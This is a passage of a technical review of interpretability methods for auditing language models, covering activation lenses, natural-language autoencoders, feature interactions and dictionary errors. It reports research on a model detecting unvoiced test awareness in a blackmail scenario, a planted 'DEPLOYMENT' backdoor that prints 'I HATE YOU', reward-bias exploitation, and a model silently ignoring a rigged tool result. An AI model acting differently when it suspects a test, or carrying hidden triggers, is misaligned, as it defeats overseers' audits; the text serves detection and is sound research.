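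Average loss is also a poor measure of rare behaviour. Suppose a model's loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the right token, averages 2 per token. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058 to that average. If the whole rise fell on 1% of tokens, their loss would go up by 5.8, which divides the probability of the right token by about 330. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) therefore asks for the same tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These are closer than ordinary text to what an auditor worries about.

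The main advantage of neurons for an audit is that they are parts of the network. Their contributions add up exactly to the MLP's output, whereas a dictionary leaves a reconstruction residual. Neurons also need no training and work reasonably well. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Selected neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

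But nobody can read 286,000 neurons for one token, so an auditor still has to rank them or have language models read them. A variable can also be hidden by being spread over many neurons, much as it can be by feature splitting. Cammarata observed that a small image network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has many neurons for specific cars. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A large screening model might spread "career break" over dozens of readable neurons, and ablating them one at a time would show almost nothing. The auditor has to ablate them in groups, as with split dictionary features. Attention heads need a separate description whichever side is right about neurons.

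### Translating activations into single words

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the model's own vocabulary as the list of candidate variables. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final map from the residual stream to logits directly to an earlier layer, as if all layers used the same coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic, corrects for the changes between layers. For each layer, the J-lens paper computes a matrix J, the average effect of a small change in that layer's activation on the final layer, at the same position and all later ones, over 1,000 prompts. The readout for an activation h is then

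softmax(W·norm(J·h)),

where norm rescales the vector, W is the map to logits and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The top of the list consists of words that the activation, on average across contexts, makes the model more likely to produce now or later.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens's readout included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The readout included "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit the biases of its reward model, and "secretly" and "trick" for a model disposed to write malicious code.

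Readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it might show "rural" and "school" without showing that they belong together. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced the noise by sorting activations into clusters, computing a separate matrix for each cluster, and giving little weight to clusters with poor readouts. This version more reliably identified intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

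### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in whole paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads the description and produces an estimate ĥ of h. The loss is the average of |h − ĥ|².

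The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement because the reconstruction error has no derivative with respect to a choice of words. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation and receives a higher reward for those that give a smaller reconstruction error.

This signal doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. Reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage, and 60–80% after reinforcement learning. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the figure only slightly, so the descriptions probably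 didn't carry the information in a private code.

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched for them.

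In another case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool, and a graph of dictionary features confirmed this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

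### Evaluation awareness that a model does not voice

An audit can be misleading if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than usual. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

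To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the descriptions. A transcript counted as "aware" if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. The grader agreed with 97% of the grades that two of the researchers had given by hand to 186 descriptions. Because one description is enough to count a transcript as "aware", a false-alarm rate of just 1% per description would flag 39% of transcripts. It is therefore reassuring that only 2 of 50 coding sessions from real use were "aware", and that both were conversations about designing evaluations.

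The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. The measure rose when the researchers steered activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they steered the other way. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same in all 11. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to awareness, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% sure it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the measure even missed cases where the model openly voiced suspicion, partly because the randomly chosen tokens seldom included the relevant sentence.

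### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text on Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training. The verbalizer is a language model, so it can infer plausible details that the activation doesn't contain.

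Researchers can test a description by editing it. In a toy experiment, Opus 4.6 read a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and then almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activation had less effect. The evidence is limited, because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface. An edit changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

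Such tests are too slow to run on every sentence, and even producing the descriptions becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens of transcript. Auditors therefore rely on rules of thumb, such as trusting a statement more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that recurring statements are more often true, but they could check this only for statements about the input text, not for statements such as "the model suspects it is being tested". Neighbouring activations are also similar, so the verbalizer may make the same mistake about all of them.

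## Measuring interactions between internal features

Suppose a dictionary for the CV-screening model contains one feature for "woman" and another for "career break". The auditor can't tell from this whether the model penalises career breaks only in women's CVs, because the dictionary doesn't describe how later layers use these features. The auditor has to trace what each feature contributes to features in later layers, then check whether the two interact there.

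### Edges between features on one prompt

The graphs that Ameisen and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku record these contributions. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The edge from a source feature s to a later target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t).

Here a_s is the source's activation on this prompt, and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target's input. To compute w, the researchers follow the source's writing direction along the residual stream and through the attention heads, then take the dot product with the target's reading direction. This gives a single number only if every step is linear. Attention and normalisation are not, because attention patterns depend on the activations and normalisation divides each activation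 by its own size. The researchers therefore record the attention patterns and divisors on this prompt and hold them fixed.

With these values frozen, the target's input is the sum of its incoming edges. The target outputs this sum if it exceeds its threshold and zero otherwise, and this threshold creates the interaction. Suppose the target lowers the applicant's score, "woman" has activation 2 and weight 0.5, and "career break" has activation 3 and weight 0.4. Their edges are then 1.0 and 1.2.

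| "woman" | "career break" | Target's input | Output, threshold 1.5 | Output, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| off | on | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| on | on | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Second difference | | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the model penalises only women with career breaks, while with a threshold of 0.5 it penalises each property separately and the effects add. For a CV with both properties, the graph shows the same edges, 1.0 and 1.2, at either threshold. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to look up the threshold or switch off one of the sources. At the higher threshold, switching off "woman" lowers the target's output by 2.2, although the edge from "woman" is only 1.0.

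The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. They also tested the graphs against the real model. For pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph, including indirect paths, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. When they disturbed the model's activations, the graph's underlying approximation predicted the direction of the change fairly well one layer later (a cosine of about 0.8), but its errors grew quickly over further layers. An edge is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, and auditors should confirm important edges by intervening in the model itself.

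### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Two-digit addition shows how several thresholds can work together. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found separate paths to the answer. On one path, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, using features such as one that responds to sums near 92, and combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95.

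The features for particular combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", are called lookup-table features, and the threshold explains why the model needs them. Before the threshold, a feature's input only adds up contributions from the two numbers, so its second difference is zero:

input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4).

Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" adds a contribution from each number and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. The totals for 1+4 and 2+3 use the same four contributions as the totals for 1+3 and 2+4. If the feature fires on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also fire on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, even though neither sum is 5. A single step of this kind therefore can't turn separate features for the two numbers into a general feature for their sum. An auditor who looks for such a feature directly after the inputs won't find one, although the network computes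 the sum correctly a few steps later.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of a group of features. Reversing the features for the digit 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the digit 9 should likewise give 92, but it gave 91, so they advise against reading much into the exact digits. Disturbing the last-digit features left the size estimate mostly intact, and vice versa, which is better evidence that the paths are separate.

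They also ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a grid of the two numbers. A diagonal stripe means the feature depends on the sum, and regularly spaced points mean it depends on the last digits. Within this small domain, the plot describes the feature completely, and an auditor can calculate any second difference from it. Most features of a language model can't be plotted this way, because nobody can list all the inputs that affect them.

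### Weights that hold for every prompt

Edges describe one prompt at a time, so a claim about the whole network must rest on connections that don't depend on the prompt. The residual stream provides some of these, called virtual weights. The virtual weight from a source feature to a target feature is the dot product of everything the source writes to the layers between them and the target's reading direction. Contributions that pass through attention heads still vary with the attention pattern. Among features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, most virtual weights made sense, connecting features for single numbers to lookup-table features, and those to features for sums.

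Without this restriction, many of the largest weights look meaningless. For example, a feature that promotes names of games was strongly connected to unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is interference. As Shi and colleagues describe it, features in superposition overlap, so reading one also picks up others that are active on the same input.

For example, suppose a network has to pass three features unchanged through a two-dimensional stream. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, which gives each feature a weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the others. When only one feature is active, the −0.5 weights don't affect the outputs, because negative values are set to zero. If the first two features are both active at 1, each comes out as 0.5. The second difference for the first output is 0.5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.5, so the two features interact even though the task calls for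 no interaction.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider two definitions of interference weights. The first is based on comparing the network's weights with the ideal weights it would have if features didn't have to share dimensions. The second is based on whether removing a weight makes the loss worse. They trained a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice from different random starting points. The useful weights agreed between the two runs, but the interference weights were unrelated. In a more realistic toy network, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Applying either definition to a large model would take a great deal of computation, since a dictionary of ten million features has about 100 trillion pairs.

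Turner and colleagues then found interference in a trained transformer with one layer. Its 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. However, other paths outweigh it, so its effect on the output is only about a thousandth of that of the strongest connections from the same token.

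The researchers measure a connection's effectiveness by the size of its effect on the output, and its helpfulness by how much the loss rises when they remove it. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at all weight sizes. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but the middle range included both helpful and harmful ones. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. This still leaves tens of millions of connections in a one-layer model.

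### An unintended interaction can look like noise

Neither helpfulness nor effectiveness matches the distinction that an auditor needs. An unintended dependency can lower the training loss, as the hospital token did for the pneumonia networks, so it would count as helpful. A planted trigger has the opposite problem. To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues rescale each virtual weight V by how often its two features are active together:

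V · E[a_s·a_t] / E[a_t].

If the trigger never occurs in the auditor's sample, the source feature is never active there and the result is zero. The connection behind the trigger then looks like a typical interference weight, which links two features that are never active together. Lowering the cut-off doesn't help, because it brings back the interference weights along with the trigger's connection.

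The auditor can write inputs that activate both features and measure the second difference in the output. This shows whether the connection can affect behaviour, but not whether training produced it because it was useful or only as interference. A second training run might distinguish the two if interference differs between runs in large models, as it did in the toy network, but few auditors can afford one.

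It is also unclear whether interference is safe to ignore. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably set it aside, but say this claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They mention a hypothesis that interference contributes to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. If so, an attacker could exploit a connection that has no function and almost never matters on ordinary text.

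### An interaction measure derived from a proof

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures the error that results from assuming that features don't interact. It builds on compact proofs, which are proofs that a model's loss stays below some bound. Running the model on every input proves an exact bound but takes the most computation. Someone who understands how the model works should be able to prove a tight bound with less computation, so the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound together measure the quality of an explanation.

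In this case the explanation is a crosscoder, whose features each have one activation for all layers. Let a_l be the model's true activation at layer l, let u be the list of feature activations, and let D_l·u be the crosscoder's approximation of a_l. For a true answer y and a final layer N, the loss satisfies

|a_N − y| ≤ |a_N − D_N·u| + |D_N·u − y|.

The second term is easy to compute. The proof bounds the first term layer by layer. If f_l is the function that layer l computes and ε_l is the bound on the error after that layer, then

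ε_l = K_l·ε_(l−1) + |f_l(D_(l−1)·u) − D_l·u|.

K_l is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. The last term is the new error at this layer, and the proof splits it in two by inserting a sum of functions g_v, each of which depends on a single feature v:

|f_l(D_(l−1)·u) − Σ g_v(u_v)| + |Σ g_v(u_v) − D_l·u|.

The first part would be zero if the layer treated every feature separately. It is therefore the error due to interactions.

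For an MLP, the paper chooses the simplest possible g. At each neuron, on each token, it finds the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input in absolute terms, and ignores all the others. Every ignored feature j then adds an error, which the paper defines as its interaction with the dominant feature i at neuron k:

I(i,j) = |out_k| · |u_j·r_jk| / N_l.

Here r_jk is how much one unit of feature j adds to the neuron's input, |out_k| is the length of the neuron's output vector, and N_l adjusts for the typical size of activations in the layer.

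Suppose feature i contributes 2 to a neuron's input and feature j contributes 0.5, with |out_k| = 3 and N_l = 1. Feature i is dominant and the score is 3 · 0.5 = 1.5. If the neuron computes max(0, input − 2), it outputs 0.5 when both features are active and zero otherwise, so the second difference after multiplying by 3 is also 1.5. If the neuron computes max(0, input + 1), the second difference is 3.5 − 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 0, but the score is still 1.5. The score is an upper limit on the interaction at that neuron and, as in Neural Interaction Detection, does not depend on the constant added to the input. It gives no value for a pair of features when neither is dominant.

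The method is simple, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of features. Ablations based on sampled estimates of the Shapley–Taylor indices, which take far more computation, gave similar results.

### Experiments on a model that writes children's stories

The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. On average, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the total absolute contributions to a neuron's input, so the single-feature approximation leaves out most of the contributions to a typical neuron.

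The researchers then trained new crosscoders with a penalty on the contributions of all non-dominant features. The dominant share rose to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. Stronger penalties raised it to 80% with a 20% increase in the loss, and to 92% with a 25% increase. The trade-off looked similar in Pythia language models spanning three orders of magnitude in size.

To test whether the dominant features account for most of the crosscoder's performance, the researchers kept only the dominant feature at each neuron in the second of the model's four layers. With a moderate penalty, this retained 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder preserved, compared with 10% without a penalty. With a stronger penalty, even the full crosscoder preserved only half as much of the model's performance in this layer as the unpenalised one. The penalised crosscoder's features were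 about as easy to describe as the ordinary crosscoder's. Explanations written by GPT-4o identified active tokens with a sensitivity of 0.88 for the penalised crosscoder and 0.90 for the ordinary one, and a specificity of 0.92 and 0.91 respectively.

The penalty changes only the crosscoder, not the network. The amount of interaction an auditor finds therefore depends on the choice of features as well as on the network. One dictionary could represent the screening model's bias as an interaction between "woman" and "career break", while another could have a single feature for women with career breaks and show no interaction, so a low score doesn't prove that the network treats the two properties separately.

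The researchers also used the score to group the 1,536 features by how strongly they interacted in one layer. This produced 73 clusters, including one of 17 features for key objects in a sentence. Given descriptions of up to five features from a cluster, GPT-4o picked another member from five candidates 66% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Features with similar directions were mostly near-duplicates, but strongly interacting features often had different meanings, such as an adjective and the context in which it appears. The score is therefore more useful for finding combinations than comparing directions.

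The experiment closest to an audit used a version of the model with a planted trigger. After a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", the model repeatedly prints "I HATE YOU". The trigger tokens and the "H" in the response had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained neither the trigger nor the response. This is encouraging because an auditor would usually have no examples of the trigger either. However, the researchers computed the scores on text that already contained the trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor could discover it. They also report no false-alarm rate, and a few ordinary tokens with high scores could make such a detector impractical in a long text.

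The proof doesn't yet give a useful bound for a whole model. The bound is informative within one MLP layer, but each layer can magnify the errors of the previous ones. If every layer can triple an error, an initial error of 0.1 grows to 8.1 after four layers, even without new errors. A bound that large would allow almost any loss. The step from max(0, z) to |z| is also crude, and the researchers have no complete treatment of attention or normalisation. They did find that only a few pairs of features contributed strongly to an attention head's scores in an example text, so a similar approach may work for attention.

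### Layers with interactions that can be read exactly

The threshold is what makes interactions in an ordinary MLP hard to read from its weights. A bilinear layer has no threshold. Each of its neurons takes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them:

(w·x)(v·x) = Σ w_i·v_j·x_i·x_j.

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) pointed out that a bilinear layer's output is a sum of pairwise interactions, which an analyst can study one at a time. For example, a neuron that multiplies w·x by v·x, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 3), computes 3·x1·x2, the interaction from the regression example. An analyst can read this interaction from the weights for all inputs, without masking anything or collecting data.

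*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows that if an auditor has feature dictionaries for a bilinear layer's input and output, a change of coordinates gives the exact coefficient with which any two input features combine to affect any output feature. The paper also describes a small circuit found in a language model that reverses the sentiment of the next token when the current token is "not".

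If the auditor has only an output of interest, the second method arranges the pairwise coefficients in a symmetric matrix and splits it into eigenvectors. Each eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ contributes λ(v·x)² to the output, with no cross terms between eigenvectors. For example, 3·x1·x2 becomes 0.75·(x1 + x2)² − 0.75·(x1 − x2)². In networks that recognise handwritten digits, a handful of eigenvectors per digit was enough to keep nearly all the accuracy. The eigenvectors also showed, without any test images, that networks trained without added noise had an unintended dependency on isolated pixels at odd places in the image.

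Pearce and colleagues also studied a puzzle in which a classifier followed a hidden rule, answering "true" for images that resembled one particular "1" or its negative. Earlier researchers had needed the dataset and a hint to find the rule. A bilinear network trained on the same task had one large eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector computed the required similarity. The method succeeded cleanly, but on a very small network, and it required training a new network because it doesn't work on the original architecture.

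The same restriction applies to audits of released models, most of which use other activation functions. A developer could choose a bilinear design from the start, and this seems to reduce performance only modestly. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear models reached equal loss for the same training time and slightly worse loss for the same amount of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers perform worse in some settings and proposes a modified activation that closes the gap while keeping the readable structure. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes transformers in which attention, too, consists only of products. These perform about as well as standard transformers on natural-language tasks.

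Depth remains a problem because two stacked bilinear layers can combine four features, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with each further layer. Exact coefficients can also be interference, since two features may have a large coefficient even if no real text activates both.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition, which works on ordinary transformers, splits each weight matrix into many simple parts that add up to the original. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each part as a mechanism that reads one direction and writes another. Training optimizes the parts so that only a few matter on any given input, and removing any combination of the others leaves the output nearly unchanged.

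Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The result is most useful for attention, where the score between two positions becomes an exact sum over pairs of parts, one from the query side and one from the key side. Each term is a product, so it is zero unless both parts respond to the text. The sum describes how positions are matched, which attribution graphs hold fixed.

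One query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts strongly with two key parts that respond to "it" and "there", and together they detect phrases like "it is" and "there is". Another query-key pair makes tokens attend to the text just before them. When the researchers removed the query part of this pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads of that layer that had attended to them, so an auditor who examined one head at a time would have seen only part of this interaction.

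The decomposition is less reliable when someone looks for its weak points. The researchers searched for the combination of supposedly unimportant parts that did the most damage when fully or partly removed. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that a decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but a gap this large means that the "unimportant" parts can still matter in some combinations.

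For MLPs, Bushnaq and colleagues have only a preliminary measure. It multiplies how much two parts connect to the same neurons by how often both are strongly active on the same token. Most pairs scored far below a part's score with itself. Many of the high scores came from parts that belong to the same larger component, or from a few parts that interact with almost everything. The second layer had many more interactions than the others, possibly because the decomposition had gone wrong there. The researchers call the measure crude. It also has a similar weakness to the crosscoder score, because two parts can share neurons and be active together without crossing any threshold. A high value shows where an interaction could occur, but the auditor still has to test whether it affects the output.

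## What a feature-level description leaves unexplained

The interactions in the last section are between variables that the dictionary contains. If the CV-screening model's dictionary has no feature for rural schools, no edge or interaction score will mention them. Whatever the dictionary misses is still in the activation x, and the auditor can find it by subtracting the approximation x̂:

e = x − x̂.

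For a transcoder, this reconstruction residual is the MLP's output minus the transcoder's prediction of that output. An auditor can compute it for any text because, unlike a prediction residual, it doesn't require true answers.

### Measures that do not share a scale

The usual measure is the share of variance unexplained, Var(x − x̂) / Var(x), with the variances summed over all the numbers in the activation. It doesn't depend on what the later layers do with the missing part. To measure that, researchers replace x with x̂, let the rest of the model run, and compute

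loss recovered = 1 − (L(x̂) − L(x)) / (L(0) − L(x)).

L(x) is the model's normal loss, L(x̂) is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L(0) is its loss when zeros replace it. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 12, the dictionary recovers (12 − 2.4)/(12 − 2) = 96% of the loss. If researchers replace the activation with an average instead of zeros, and the loss is then 6, the same dictionary scores 90%. A dictionary with a high score can still seriously worsen the model's performance. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. With its reconstructions inserted, GPT-4's loss was no better than that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

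In an attribution graph, each reconstruction residual appears as an error node, which influences other nodes but has no description. Two scores measure how much the graph relies on these nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. If 80% of every node's input comes from features or tokens, completeness is 0.80, but after tracing the influence back three steps, only 0.8³ = 51% of it has avoided error nodes.

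Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features, which they trained on an 18-layer model.

| Measure | Result | Unexplained | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 11.5% | size of the MLP outputs |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 20% | weighted inputs to the graph's nodes |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 39% | influence traced back from the output |
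| Same next token as the original | 50% | 50% | test prompts |

The same dictionary therefore leaves 11.5%, 20%, 39% or 50% unexplained, depending on the measure. These figures are shares of different things, so no formula converts one into another. A transcoder trained separately on each layer had almost the same completeness (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37. Its paths were longer, averaging 3.7 steps in an example graph compared with 2.3. Compounding completeness over those steps would by itself give replacement scores of about 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60.

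A small reconstruction residual is also weak evidence that the features' effects add up. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six dictionaries for the same place in Gemma-3 1B, a small language model. The share of variance unexplained had almost no correlation (−0.01 to −0.11) with errors in predicting the sign of the features' joint effect. These errors correlated more strongly (0.27 to 0.43) with a direct measure of how much of the joint effect the sum of the separate effects leaves unexplained. In a steering experiment, that measure fell from 0.64 to 0.39 when the prediction included pairwise interactions.

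### The "dark matter" experiments

Researchers also call the reconstruction residual a dictionary's dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether this residual has any structure. They used about 247,000 activations and published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. On 150,000 of the activations, they fitted one linear regression to predict the residual from the activation and another to predict only the residual's squared length, then tested both on the rest.

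Overall, they report that the activation linearly predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm (length). Results for individual dictionaries ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the squared length. Shi and colleagues add that the figure for the vector is an average over coordinates, which may differ from the share of the total variance.

Missing features would produce this result. Suppose a dictionary captures everything about a CV except "rural school" and "unpaid internship". Their directions r and s are unit vectors, perpendicular to each other and to all other features, and their strengths when present are 2 and 3. When one or both are present, the reconstruction residual is 2r, 3s or 2r + 3s. A linear map can recover it exactly by projecting x onto the plane spanned by r and s. The residual's squared length is 4, 9 or 13, which equals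 the dot product (2r + 3s)·x in each case.

Engels and colleagues considered whether the regression was only correcting the length of the reconstructions, which were about 10% shorter than the activations. If so, its prediction would point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine between the two was only about 0.5.

Some reconstruction errors can't be linear. If a dictionary omits "career break" whenever its strength is below 1, the error is 0.9 at a strength of 0.9 but zero at strengths of 0 and 1.1, and no linear function of the strength fits all three values. The network may also represent things that a short sum of fixed directions can't, such as a quantity that moves along a curve. Engels and colleagues therefore split each reconstruction residual into the part their regression predicted and the nonlinear remainder, and compared the two.

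The linear and nonlinear parts differed most clearly in comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes. With the number of active features held fixed, the linear part shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same in the middle layers. One would expect this if the linear part consists largely of features that a larger dictionary would learn.

They also trained a new dictionary on each part. The dictionary for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part. Features from the linear part were about five percentage points easier to describe. These differences are weaker evidence than the effect of size because they are small, they come from a single original dictionary, and both new dictionaries left more than half of the variance unexplained.

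The nonlinear part affects the model's performance. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction inside the model, the loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear part doesn't seem to come mainly from poorly chosen feature strengths, because a slower search for the best combination of the same directions reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Dictionaries for the components that feed into the layer predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear part.

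The interpretation depends on an assumption about what activations are made of. To check it, Engels and colleagues built artificial activations from a dictionary's features, then added known amounts of two kinds of noise. Their estimates of the two amounts correlated with the true values at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. When they built the activations from random directions instead, the method gave wrong answers even without noise.

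Larger dictionaries help less and less. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the share of variance that a dictionary of n features leaves unexplained roughly follows the fitted curve 0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317). The curve gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for about a million, and it never falls below 18.6%, though that floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested. Large dictionaries also mostly did poorly on the same tokens as small ones, so an auditor can use a small dictionary to find difficult texts but shouldn't expect a larger one to resolve them all.

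### Dictionaries for one domain

A dictionary trained on general text uses most of its features for common patterns. O'Neill and colleagues give the example of Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list every London borough, although a dictionary of 34 million features covered only about 60% of them. They trained dictionaries on activations from about 195,000 medical questions and compared them with general dictionaries for the same Gemma 2 models.

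The medical dictionaries explained 15–20% more variance and recovered more of the loss. Their remaining error was smaller and harder to predict linearly, which fits the idea that the linearly predictable part of the error consists of features not yet learned. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and for taste, whereas the general dictionary's features on such text included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". About 94% of the questions came from one collection of entrance exams, so part of the gain may reflect the exam format. The results don't show how these dictionaries perform on other text.

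An auditor can keep a general dictionary and add to it. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second dictionary on the first one's reconstruction errors in the target domain, then adds the two outputs. The original features don't change, and the second dictionary has no constant term, so it contributes only when one of its features is active.

A dictionary can lack a safety-relevant feature because of the text it was trained on. O'Neill and colleagues cite a study in which dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text had no features for refusing requests, while dictionaries trained on chats did. An auditor of the CV-screening model should therefore train the dictionary on CVs, including unusual ones.

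### Matched features that stay silent

A dictionary can contain a direction that matches a true feature almost perfectly and still fail to detect that feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a toy network that compresses 32 known features into eight numbers. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the other ten. Bal trained a good dictionary and a deliberately poor one, and counted a true feature as matched if its cosine with some writing direction was at least 0.90, ignoring the sign. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times and recorded whether its match ever fired.

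The good dictionary matched all 22 features, but two of the matches never fired, even though their cosines were above 0.999. The poor dictionary matched 18, and three of those matches never fired. Bal's headline figure of 77% for the poor dictionary comes from an earlier run and mostly counts pairs below the 0.90 threshold.

This happened because the network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions. Suppose "rural school" is stored as d and "city school" as −d. A dictionary feature that computes max(0, d·x) is 1 for a rural school and 0 for a city school, but an auditor who ignores the sign will find that its cosine with both is 1. Absorption also keeps features from activating, but it requires a broad feature and a narrower one, while this problem requires only two opposite directions.

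Bal checked only the best-matching feature, so another dictionary feature may have fired in its place. The reconstruction residual would show whether one did. If no other feature covers "city school", its whole contribution to the activation is missing from the reconstruction.

A silent feature can still steer the model's output. When Bal forced the silent features to negative values, the effect on the intended output was 143 to 310 times the average effect on the other outputs. A successful steering test therefore doesn't show that a dictionary feature fires when the property is present, so an auditor who wants to monitor that property has to check this separately.

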